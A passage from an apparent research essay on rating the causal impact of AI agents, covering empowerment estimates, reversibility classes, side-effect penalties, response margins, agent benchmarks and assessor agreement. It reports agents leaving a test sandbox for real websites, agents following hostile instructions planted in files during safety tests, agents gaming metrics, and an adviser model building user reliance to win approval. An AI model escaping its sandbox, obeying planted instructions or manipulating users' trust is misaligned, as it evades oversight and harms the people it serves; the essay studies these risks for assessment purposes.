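2. Use a language model to turn the texts into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state come out close together.
3. Train two scoring networks to pick out the true later observation from a batch that includes observations from other runs. One gets only the earlier observation, and the other also gets the action.
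4. Subtract the first network's score from the second's and average the differences.

The average approximates the following quantity:

effective empowerment = average of log [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

If knowing the action makes the later state much easier to identify, the action probably helped determine that state. If knowing the action makes no difference, the agent had no influence that the estimator could detect.

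Song and colleagues checked the estimates in the grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlations between the estimated and true values were 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that all the states were in the right order. After they had a language model reword the observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits in the grid world, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

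These results support using EELMA to rank states more than to measure their empowerment in bits. With unaltered text, its typical error in the Tower of Hanoi was 0.158 bits, which is large when the true average is about 0.3. An appendix reports that when the text was reworded, EELMA's average estimate there fell to 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true value. Errors this large would make the estimates unreliable for a regulator who needed to know whether an agent was above or below a cut-off.

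Asking a language model to judge empowerment directly did worse. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition and a summary of the observed moves, and its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. But they asked for a score from 0 to 10 rather than a number of bits, which may account for part of the gap.

### Results on websites and customer service

Song and colleagues then tested EELMA on WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding a product's price range. They used four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, modelled on GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration panel, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The reward shrinks with each step an agent takes, so the ranking depends on speed as well as task completion. On the Reddit site, o3 completed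 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but GPT-4o was quicker, earned more reward and had nearly twice the empowerment (0.71 bits against 0.39).

When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. This was still higher than for simpler measures, such as the number of different states an agent visited. But the drop suggests that scores are much harder to compare across sites than within one, and a common measure would have to cover environments that differ far more than four websites do. The models were also weak by current standards, and the three from OpenAI failed more than 80% of their tasks on every site.

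On the fourth site, Shopping, higher empowerment did not go with higher reward, one of three results that went against the general pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already move around the shop well enough but were limited by their reasoning about prices. This counts against empowerment as a measure of *capability*, which is how they wanted to use it, but not necessarily as a measure of impact. An agent that can reach every page of a shop but misreads the prices could still place many wrong orders.

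On the Reddit site, Qwen performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment, usually for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the resulting score as inflated because the outside pages had nothing to do with the task. For rating causal impact potential, however, a higher score could be a useful warning that an agent has left its sandbox. But it doesn't show that Qwen changed anything outside. Opening a new page changes what the agent sees, as does changing the page itself, and EELMA's score does not separate the two.

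The third result, from τ-bench, is a failure for both purposes. In this test, agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with size across three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones kept inventing invalid tool calls. Different invalid calls produced different error messages, so EELMA found a strong link between actions and results, even though the agents controlled little more than which error message they received.

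### Gaining administrator access

An agent's potential can jump when it obtains a new permission, and Song and colleagues tested whether EELMA would detect this. They changed the shop administration site so that agents were no longer logged in at the start. To reach the main panel, an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and neither did GPT-4o without memory, in 20 attempts.

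Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username alone doesn't give access. EELMA used neither a list of important actions nor a reward for logging in, so a similar method might help a monitoring system detect when an agent gains access that nobody thought to prohibit.

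The result is less helpful for a rating before deployment. The password was just as available to GPT-4o-mini, but the model never used it, so its effective empowerment would not jump. An assessor who relied on that figure would miss what a slightly better model could do with the same access. To find out, the assessor could log the agent in as an administrator and measure again, or list what an administrator can do.

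### Changes that matter and influence over people

Empowerment does not reflect how much a change matters. An agent that can set a hospital lamp to any of 256 brightness levels has 8 bits of empowerment, while one that can only switch a ventilator on or off has 1 bit. The agent from the first section, which could rearrange every grain of sand on an uninhabited island, would have more than either.

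The lamp and the ventilator are in the same room, so both agents would be in the physical column. The lamp agent could therefore still get the higher rating, even if Kasirzadeh and Gabriel answered that empowerment is meant to grade only control and that the environment type accounts for what is at stake.

Other measures take value into account. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses one called POWER, which is based on how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Someone has to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) also objects that POWER doesn't separate control from luck, since a state would score highly if good things happened there whatever the agent did. Oberman prefers empowerment on both counts, but uses it only as a sanity check because it has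 no connection to anyone's goals and so can't measure how much a person has lost.

A sector could build importance into its list of states. If a hospital's list recorded only whether the patient was stable, injured or dead, all 256 lamp settings would normally leave the patient in the same state, and the lamp agent would score 0. The ventilator agent would keep its 1 bit. Choosing the states would still involve a value judgement, but it would be written down where others could challenge it. Scores would still not be comparable across sectors, because a bit on a hospital's list and a bit on a stock exchange's could stand for very different amounts of harm.

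Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also does not capture an agent's indirect influence on what others believe and decide. This gap comes more from how they apply the definition than from the definition itself, since S can include a person's later actions. For example, suppose an AI adviser can recommend any of four trades to a client who would otherwise make none. If the client follows the advice 75% of the time, the adviser's empowerment over the client's account is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for an AI trader that places the same four orders directly. If the client follows the advice 10% of the time, the adviser's empowerment is 0.2 bits. This improves on the mediated column of the efficacy matrix, which gives the adviser the same rating at both rates.

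How often people follow advice can change after the assessment. In Oberman's mathematical model, an adviser's own messages can increase a user's reliance on it. If each reliance-building message closes a tenth of the remaining gap, a user who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 10% of the time after one message and 19% after two. An adviser rewarded for users' approval may gain from sending such messages, depending on how long the relationship lasts. In one example, where reliance returns to zero after each session, the adviser's best strategy includes no such messages in sessions of 15 exchanges but includes them in sessions of 16. An assessor who ran only short sessions could conclude that the adviser had little influence and would not try to gain more.

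The model is deliberately simple. It represents a person's trust as a single number, and the person's reliance grows whether or not the advice is good. Real users may stop listening to an adviser that loses them money. Even so, the model shows why an assessor should measure how often people follow an agent's advice, both once before deployment and repeatedly during it.

Song and colleagues generally reply to such objections that empowerment should be used alongside other measures, including task success and explicit safety checks. They also warn that developers who optimised agents for empowerment could encourage them to game the metric or explore unsafely. As one measure among several, empowerment is most useful when the environment and the list of states stay fixed. A hospital deciding whether to give its agent one more permission could compare the agent's empowerment before and after,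 while clinicians judged separately how much the new options matter. The reply does not justify the cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67, because they would set the agent's control level from empowerment alone.

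## Reversibility, scale and speed

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name reversibility, scale and speed as possible additions to the efficacy matrix but do not define them. Lasting change already raises an agent's rating, but the matrix does not account for who could undo a change, what resources they would need or how long they would have.

### Reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each.

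| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
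| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

R1 applies only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a publicly posted message therefore does not restore the earlier state, because people may have read the message.

The same action can belong in different classes in different set-ups. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved writing in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The class can also depend on timing. In their tests on text files, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased any work a colleague had done since. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but left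 the conflict for a person to settle if both edits were on the same line.

A reversibility label alone shows little about how much someone stands to lose. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes completed settlements as irreversible. A shop that refunds $50 too much can ask for it back and loses $50 if the customer refuses, yet the refund gets the same label as deleting the only copy of an archive. *Revisable by Design* also proposes a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have effects the agent can undo exactly. An agent with nine read-only tools and one other scores 0.9 whether the tenth tool sends email or wipes a database.

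A usable rating would state who can restore the earlier state, the most it would cost them and how long they have to do it. Sufi's review of 148 draft labels shows why these details matter. His ratings matched the labels in 75 cases and were higher in 67, partly because he made different assumptions about who could reverse the change and whether outsiders had seen it. He is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the figures don't show how often independent assessors would agree.

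### Measures of side effects

Reversibility does not show how much an irreversible action destroys. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that a cooking agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state would lose the same reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it has no reason to protect the kitchen.

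Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, measures the size of the loss by how many states the agent can no longer reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if s is out of reach to 1 if the agent is already there. The agent is penalised for making states harder to reach than they would be under the stepwise inaction baseline, where it does nothing at its latest step. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so the penalty is higher.

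Attainable utility preservation measures changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to collect if its goal were i. The baseline is again doing nothing at the current step. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue most goals. The goals don't have to be well chosen, since five random ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other scoring functions and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

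The future-tasks method rewards an agent for remaining able to do tasks people might give it next. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. If a future task would take the agent n steps and the reference agent n′ steps, the agent's reward for that task is γ^max(n, n′), where γ is slightly below 1. The reward is zero if the reference agent could never complete the task, so the agent gains nothing by preventing events that would have happened without it.

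Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method in grid worlds. An agent rewarded only for reversibility avoided a vase when it could walk round it. In tasks that required some irreversible step, it caused as many side effects as an agent with no such reward. The exact version of the future-tasks method caused none, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. An approximate version handled that puzzle but caused about one side effect per run.

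### An open door and a vase

Whether an agent has had a side effect can depend on the choice of baseline. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase.

Suppose an assessor lists four states, with the door open or closed and the vase whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four, since it could break the vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two. To keep the arithmetic simple, let R be 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for any it can't. Now suppose the agent walks off and leaves the door open.

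- **Baseline: the agent never left the house.** The vase would be whole and all four states within reach. The agent has lost two of them, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.
- **Baseline: the agent did nothing at its latest step.** It would be standing outside with the door open, and the vase would break anyway. The same two states are within reach either way, so the penalty is 0.

A stepwise measure can detect the damage earlier by projecting the effects of opening the door. But the agent then receives the same penalty whether or not it later closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Attainable utility preservation would even penalise closing it, because saving the vase also changes what would otherwise have happened.

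Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start, which is another reason to rate deployments against plain inaction.

Like empowerment, these measures require someone to list the states or tasks, which is hard outside toy worlds. The future-tasks method also treats every possible goal state as equally likely, so it could give an intact vase as much weight as a living patient. All three measure what the *agent* could still do, but in a hospital the concern is what staff and patients could still do. An assessor could adapt the idea by listing the tasks staff must be able to perform the next day and counting how many the agent could prevent.

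### Scale

Scale is the largest number of people, amount of money or number of systems that a deployment could affect within a stated period. It should cover every copy of the agent that runs on the same instructions or receives the same updates. Otherwise, a firm could lower its rating by splitting one large deployment into several smaller ones.

Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human clerks' mistakes vary. A hundred copies may all misread a new form in the same way on the same morning. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook for organisations adopting agents, warns that agents sharing one underlying model can make a whole organisation vulnerable.

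Assessments need separate figures for how many people, how much money and how many systems an agent can affect. An agent that can overcharge a million customers by a cent each could affect many people but take only $10,000 in total.

### Speed

What matters about speed is whether a person has time to step in. One way to rate it is:

response margin = time until an effect is beyond recall − time a person needs to notice and stop it

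A positive margin means people can catch a mistake. The number of actions an agent takes per second is a poor substitute for this margin. An agent that queues thousands of payments a minute may leave a comfortable margin if the bank holds them overnight. An agent that acts once a week can leave none if nobody reads its log.

The margin matters less when a person has to approve each action, because the agent waits. However, Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that experienced users require approval less often. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works only if the person is quick enough, and the median turn lasted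 about 45 seconds.

Speed also affects scale. The most that a group of agents could do before someone stops them is:

number of copies × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × largest effect of one action

A spending cap or a daily limit would lower this figure.

### How often agents act irreversibly

The same Anthropic study estimated how often agents take irreversible actions. Claude scored calls for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and for autonomy, from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic didn't define the levels in between and relied on the model's general judgement. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

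By Claude's assessment, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Of all calls, 73% involved a person in some way and 0.8% were irreversible.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message the agent was moderating for an instruction. But a customer may also have people review the agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see.

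Anthropic says the risk and autonomy scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single action, but even the comparisons can look odd. Cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2 for risk, half the score for looking up patients' medical records, although some of the trades may have been simulated. Privacy rules also prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

The 0.8% depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Claude judged calls one at a time, so it could miss a series of small, reversible changes that together did lasting damage. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version.

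Even if the figure is right, 0.8% of the 998,481 calls in the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. At that rate, a company whose agents made 100,000 calls a day would take 800 such actions daily. If each call in a 100-call task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. In practice, the irreversible calls are probably concentrated in a few kinds of deployment, so the average rate may be too low for an agent that emails customers all day and too high for one that works only in a test folder.

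### Singapore's framework and the World Economic Forum's classification

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides risk factors into those that affect the severity of a failure and those that affect its likelihood. It lists reversibility under severity and autonomy under likelihood. The framework notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a contract or a sale does.

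IMDA gives less attention to scale and speed. It asks how many business processes an agent supports and how wide a range of actions it can take, but not how many people it could affect. It discusses "speed and volume" as a general risk of agentic systems, because agents can act before oversight catches a mistake and constant approval requests tire people out. It does not include speed among the factors for assessing a particular agent, and its framework sets no levels for any of the factors.

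One of its case studies shows how a company can fill the gap. Dayos, a business software firm, scored each type of IT request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, went into a fully automated tier because they were rated low in severity and "fully reversible". Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, so they would disagree. Their view seems safer for access to confidential files, because Dayos can withdraw access in seconds but can't undo what someone has already read, and its reviewer only periodically audits a sample of these cases.

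The World Economic Forum's classification of AI agents leaves out reversibility, scale and speed. Its seven dimensions, as Larsen summarises them in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, are function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. They come from *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper that preceded the playbook. Authority, meaning the permissions an agent has, gives some indication of scale. Environment refers to how complex the setting is, not whether it is physical.

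This approach handles the robot vacuum cleaner better than the efficacy matrix. Larsen describes the vacuum cleaner as having low authority in a simple environment and says a personal assistant with access to several systems needs much more scrutiny. But two agents with similar permissions in equally complex settings would differ mainly in their use case, and the assessor would have to judge from the use case alone whether anyone could undo their mistakes.

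### A refund agent and a medicine agent

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds of up to $200, and a hospital's agent releases painkiller doses through bedside infusion pumps. Each can do only one thing within fixed limits, so both have constrained control. If the assessor makes the safer choice for an agent that moves money and puts the refund agent in the physical column, both agents rate E.3.

The refund agent can issue 30 refunds a minute, and the shop's staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The bank holds each refund for six hours. The medicine agent runs 24 pumps on each of ten wards. An overdose can do serious harm within two minutes, but a nurse needs five minutes to respond.

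| | Refund agent | Medicine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a refund for six hours at little cost; after that, the shop could lose up to $200 each time | Nobody can take back a dose; a doctor may be able to counteract it, but an injury could be permanent |
| Scale before someone stops it | 600 refunds, worth up to $120,000 | 24 patients on one ward, or 240 if a faulty update reaches all ten |
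| Speed (response margin) | 5 hours 40 minutes | Minus 3 minutes |

The refund agent could affect more people and may act far more often, but the shop can put almost everything right, whereas help for patients on the wards would arrive too late. The assessor can report the three ratings side by side as an impact profile, since combining them into a single score would require putting a dollar value on harm to patients.

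The profile can also change while the efficacy rating stays the same. If the shop switched to instant refunds, the refund agent would keep its E.3 rating, but its response margin would fall from 5 hours 40 minutes to minus 20 minutes, and the shop could lose up to $120,000 before anyone stopped the agent.

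## What agent tests measure and whether assessors agree

An assessor has to find the figures in an impact profile, such as how many refunds an agent can issue before staff stop it, and a second assessor should arrive at the same figures. Companies and researchers already test agents in many ways, but they designed most of the tests to answer other questions, such as whether an agent can do a job or behaves well. A test is valid if it measures what its designers say it measures, so a valid test of skill can still be a poor test of causal impact potential.

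| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out about impact |
|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | How many set tasks an agent completes | What the agent can reach outside the test, and the effects of failed attempts |
| Behaviour test | How often an agent does something it shouldn't | How much damage one lapse could do |
| Code inspection | Which tools, limits and approval steps the code contains | Accounts and permissions that the deploying company adds |
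| Maturity ladder | Whether a product meets a series of requirements for one task | Scale, speed, and the later behaviour of products that fail early |

### Time horizons

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, also publishes the best-known benchmark figures for agents, called time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May 2026, the upper edge of METR's range.

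The highest figures are very imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks difficult enough to establish its upper limit.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that all the tasks come from software development. If each attempt were independent, an agent working at its time horizon would complete three tasks in a row only one time in eight. Benchmarks give no credit for failed attempts, but failures also matter when rating impact, because an agent that abandons a database migration halfway can do more damage than one that finishes it.

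The most important thing these tests leave out is what an agent has access to. Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are self-contained. This makes them easy to mark, but much of an agent's impact comes from its connections to other people and systems. For example, Claude Mythos Preview would have the same time horizon whether a bank let it only read a ledger or also transfer money.

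Time horizons can still help an assessor decide how far to look for what an agent could do with its access. An agent that can carry out longer sequences of steps is more likely to find options that a weaker model misses, as GPT-4o missed the administrator's password.

Benchmark results may also overstate what agents achieve in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. A hospital would learn more from testing an agent on the hospital's own work than from benchmark results.

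METR has since proposed a measure that is closer to impact because it grades how much an agent improves something, not whether it passes or fails. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human specialists would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tried this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. These results cover a single task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. But they suggest that an assessor should record an agent's budget along with its tools, because the same agent may be able to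 change more with a larger budget.

### Tests of behaviour

Behaviour tests put an agent in a situation where it could do something wrong and measure how often it does. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on one that government AI institutes ran as their third joint exercise. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

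The Singapore-led strand gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hostile instruction. The rest were harmless requests that were vague or risky to carry out, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents moved no real money or data.

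Human annotators judged whether the agent had handled each task safely. Model A, a larger model with closed weights, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller model with open weights, passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%.

These rates don't measure how much an agent could change when it fails. Suppose two customer-service agents each leak data in 1% of conversations, but one can read only a single customer's record and the other can read the whole database. They have the same pass rate, but the second has much greater potential impact.

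An agent can also pass a test because it lacks skill rather than because it is cautious. The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even if the agent then met a hostile instruction. The team suspected that the models were worse at following hostile instructions in Farsi, since many of their tool calls failed. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. On harmless tasks, lack of skill lowered the pass rate, because an agent failed if it broke a tool or refused a reasonable request. An assessor who took a low rate of harm as a sign of low potential would therefore be wrong about the Farsi agents, and the mistake might not become apparent until the models were next updated.

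The UK-led strand tested skill, using two other models and two sets of hacking puzzles with 40 and 79 tasks. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success, while the choice of puzzle set had the largest effect of anything the teams varied. Each model attempted every task ten times. On the larger set, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%, so a single attempt at any of these tasks could have produced either result.

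Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved by other means, but the faults may have made the agents look weaker than they were. When rating an agent's potential, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Inspecting an agent's code

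An assessor can also read the code that connects a model to its tools, without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They score the code for impact and oversight, and try the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Reading the code is cheaper and safer than a live test, and it measures more directly than a benchmark what an agent could do. For example, if an assessor finds a function that sends payments, they know the agent can pay somebody, even if it never has.

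An agent's payment function looks the same whether the account it draws on holds $50 or $50 million. The company that deploys the agent supplies the account, the login and the bank's daily limit, and these may not appear anywhere in the developer's code.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses code to grade how well developers have built an agent. It gives one released version of the agent 0 to 7 stripes, based on 40 capabilities such as preventing endless runs and controlling consequential actions. Language models rate each capability from 0 to 3, and a separate grade records how strong the evidence is, from written documentation up to independent testing. Anything above two stripes requires evidence from actual runs.

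When Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation, 17 earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no level because the language models' input lacked the necessary files. Stripes would be a poor measure of impact, and the paper does not present them as one. A carefully built agent that runs a power station could earn all seven, and a carelessly built one that renames photos might earn none. Stripes would be more useful for estimating how likely something is to go wrong.

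### The MLCommons maturity ladder

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, combines several kinds of test in one scheme. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scheme's levels, from R0 to R5, which a product climbs separately for each task it supports. For an airline's booking agent, the levels would work roughly as follows.

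| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task | Does well on simulated bookings |
| R1, capable | Does the task correctly in usual circumstances | Books London when the user asks for London |
| R2, bounded | Keeps to its supported tasks | Refuses to book concert tickets |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | Protects private data, obtains consent for serious actions and copes with unusual circumstances | Doesn't reveal which flight a user's ex-girlfriend is on |
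| R4, secure | Resists attack and misuse | Can't be tricked into selling below cost |
| R5, reliable | Explains its actions and behaves predictably | Can say why it chose a route |

MLCommons develops and runs the tests for a later level only once a product has met the earlier levels, although it may test the three parts of R3 in parallel. This saves work, since few buyers care whether an agent protects confidential information if it can't do its job. In a hypothetical example from the MLCommons announcement, a shop-stocking agent called BodegaBot scores 90% for capability and moves on to the later tests, while InventoryAI scores 54% and is "not eligible" for them.

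The rule suits a buyer choosing between products better than it suits an assessor of impact. If a shopkeeper installs InventoryAI anyway and gives it the shop's bank details, nobody will have tested whether it stays within its limits, even though it gets nearly half its work wrong. To rate impact, it would be better to establish first what the agent can reach and then how well it does its job.

The early results, from December 2025, cover four tasks. For airline booking, retail orders and mobile phone support, McGregor and colleagues looked at how often agents could succeed in four runs in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed in all four about 66% of the time. No agent did well enough on these three tasks to justify an R1 test. Agents running a simulated vending-machine business might have done well enough, but their scores were percentages of an arbitrary $10,000 profit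 target, and McGregor and colleagues wanted a closer look first.

Even R5 would not show how much an agent could change. The requirement to obtain consent for irreversible actions concerns reversibility, but no level depends on scale or speed. A product could in principle reach R5 whether it books one passenger's flight or reschedules an entire airline's flights.

In October 2026, Naik and colleagues still described the ladder as a prototype and cited the 2025 version. MLCommons has meanwhile published drafts on narrower subjects. Rijo (2026) reports in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* that one draft sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 types, and that MLCommons hopes to turn it into tests in 2027.

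Another draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for rating impact. It proposes a profile for each deployment that states how autonomously the agent works, in what setting, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. It divides actions into 12 classes, including reading data, drafting text for a person, contacting customers, moving funds and creating other agents. An assessor could put the bank-transfer agent under "move funds" without deciding whether money is a physical object. The controls can include caps on the value, number and speed of transactions, from which the assessor could work out the most the agent could send. Hsu and colleagues designed the profile to support a claim that an agent stays within its limits, so a deployment with very wide limits could still have a good profile.

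### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to check whether assessors agree is to give two of them the same cases and count how often their ratings match, but the match rate can be misleading when most cases are alike.

Suppose two assessors each decide which of 100 agents need heavy oversight and which need light oversight.

| | Assessor B: heavy | Assessor B: light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
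| Assessor A: heavy | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Assessor A: light | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 82 = 86 agents, which sounds good. But both assessors rate nearly everything as light, so they would often agree even if they handed out their ratings at random. The chance that both would say "heavy" is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, and the chance that both would say "light" is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792. Together these give an expected agreement of 0.804. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two assessors, corrects for this:

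kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which agents need heavy oversight. At least one assessor wanted it for 18 agents, and the assessors agreed on only four of those.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors. If each assessor had rated half the agents as heavy, the agreement expected by chance would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Naik and colleagues therefore report how often the level-setting decisions match, together with a statistic that is less sensitive to the mix. A body that publishes agreement figures for efficacy ratings should do the same, or at least publish the full table.

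On a six-level scale, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between E.3 and E.4 as heavily as one between E.0 and E.5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but someone has to decide how much. Giving the same credit for every one-level miss assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale does not establish. If a regulator imposed its main duties starting at E.3, the step from E.2 to E.3 might matter most, and the assessor should also report how often the ratings fall on the same side of that line.

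### Disagreement in practice

In the joint testing exercise, two further language models, Model C and Model D, judged the same agent runs that the human annotators had judged. In 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the humans about whether an agent had passed. For Model D, the range was 23% to 41%. The disagreements were generally most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

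These figures look worse after correcting for chance. About 35% of all runs passed. If a judge passed runs at the same rate, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55%. Disagreement of 15% would then give a kappa of 0.67, and disagreement of 41% a kappa of only 0.10. This calculation is rough because pass rates varied by language and the judges tended to be more lenient than the humans. Still, it suggests that the weaker judge was not much better than chance in its worst language.

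Many disagreements between the human annotators and the judges were about whether the task was harmful rather than how the agent behaved. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the humans marked the request as malicious but the judges marked it as harmless. In other cases, the judges identified the harm but passed an agent that had started the task and then stopped to ask a question, whereas the humans counted a partial attempt as a failure.

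Seah and colleagues report that the human annotators also disagreed with one another, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some annotators forced every run into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked runs as impossible to judge. The human labels are the best available standard for checking the judges, but some of the measured disagreement between judges and humans may come from disagreement among the humans.

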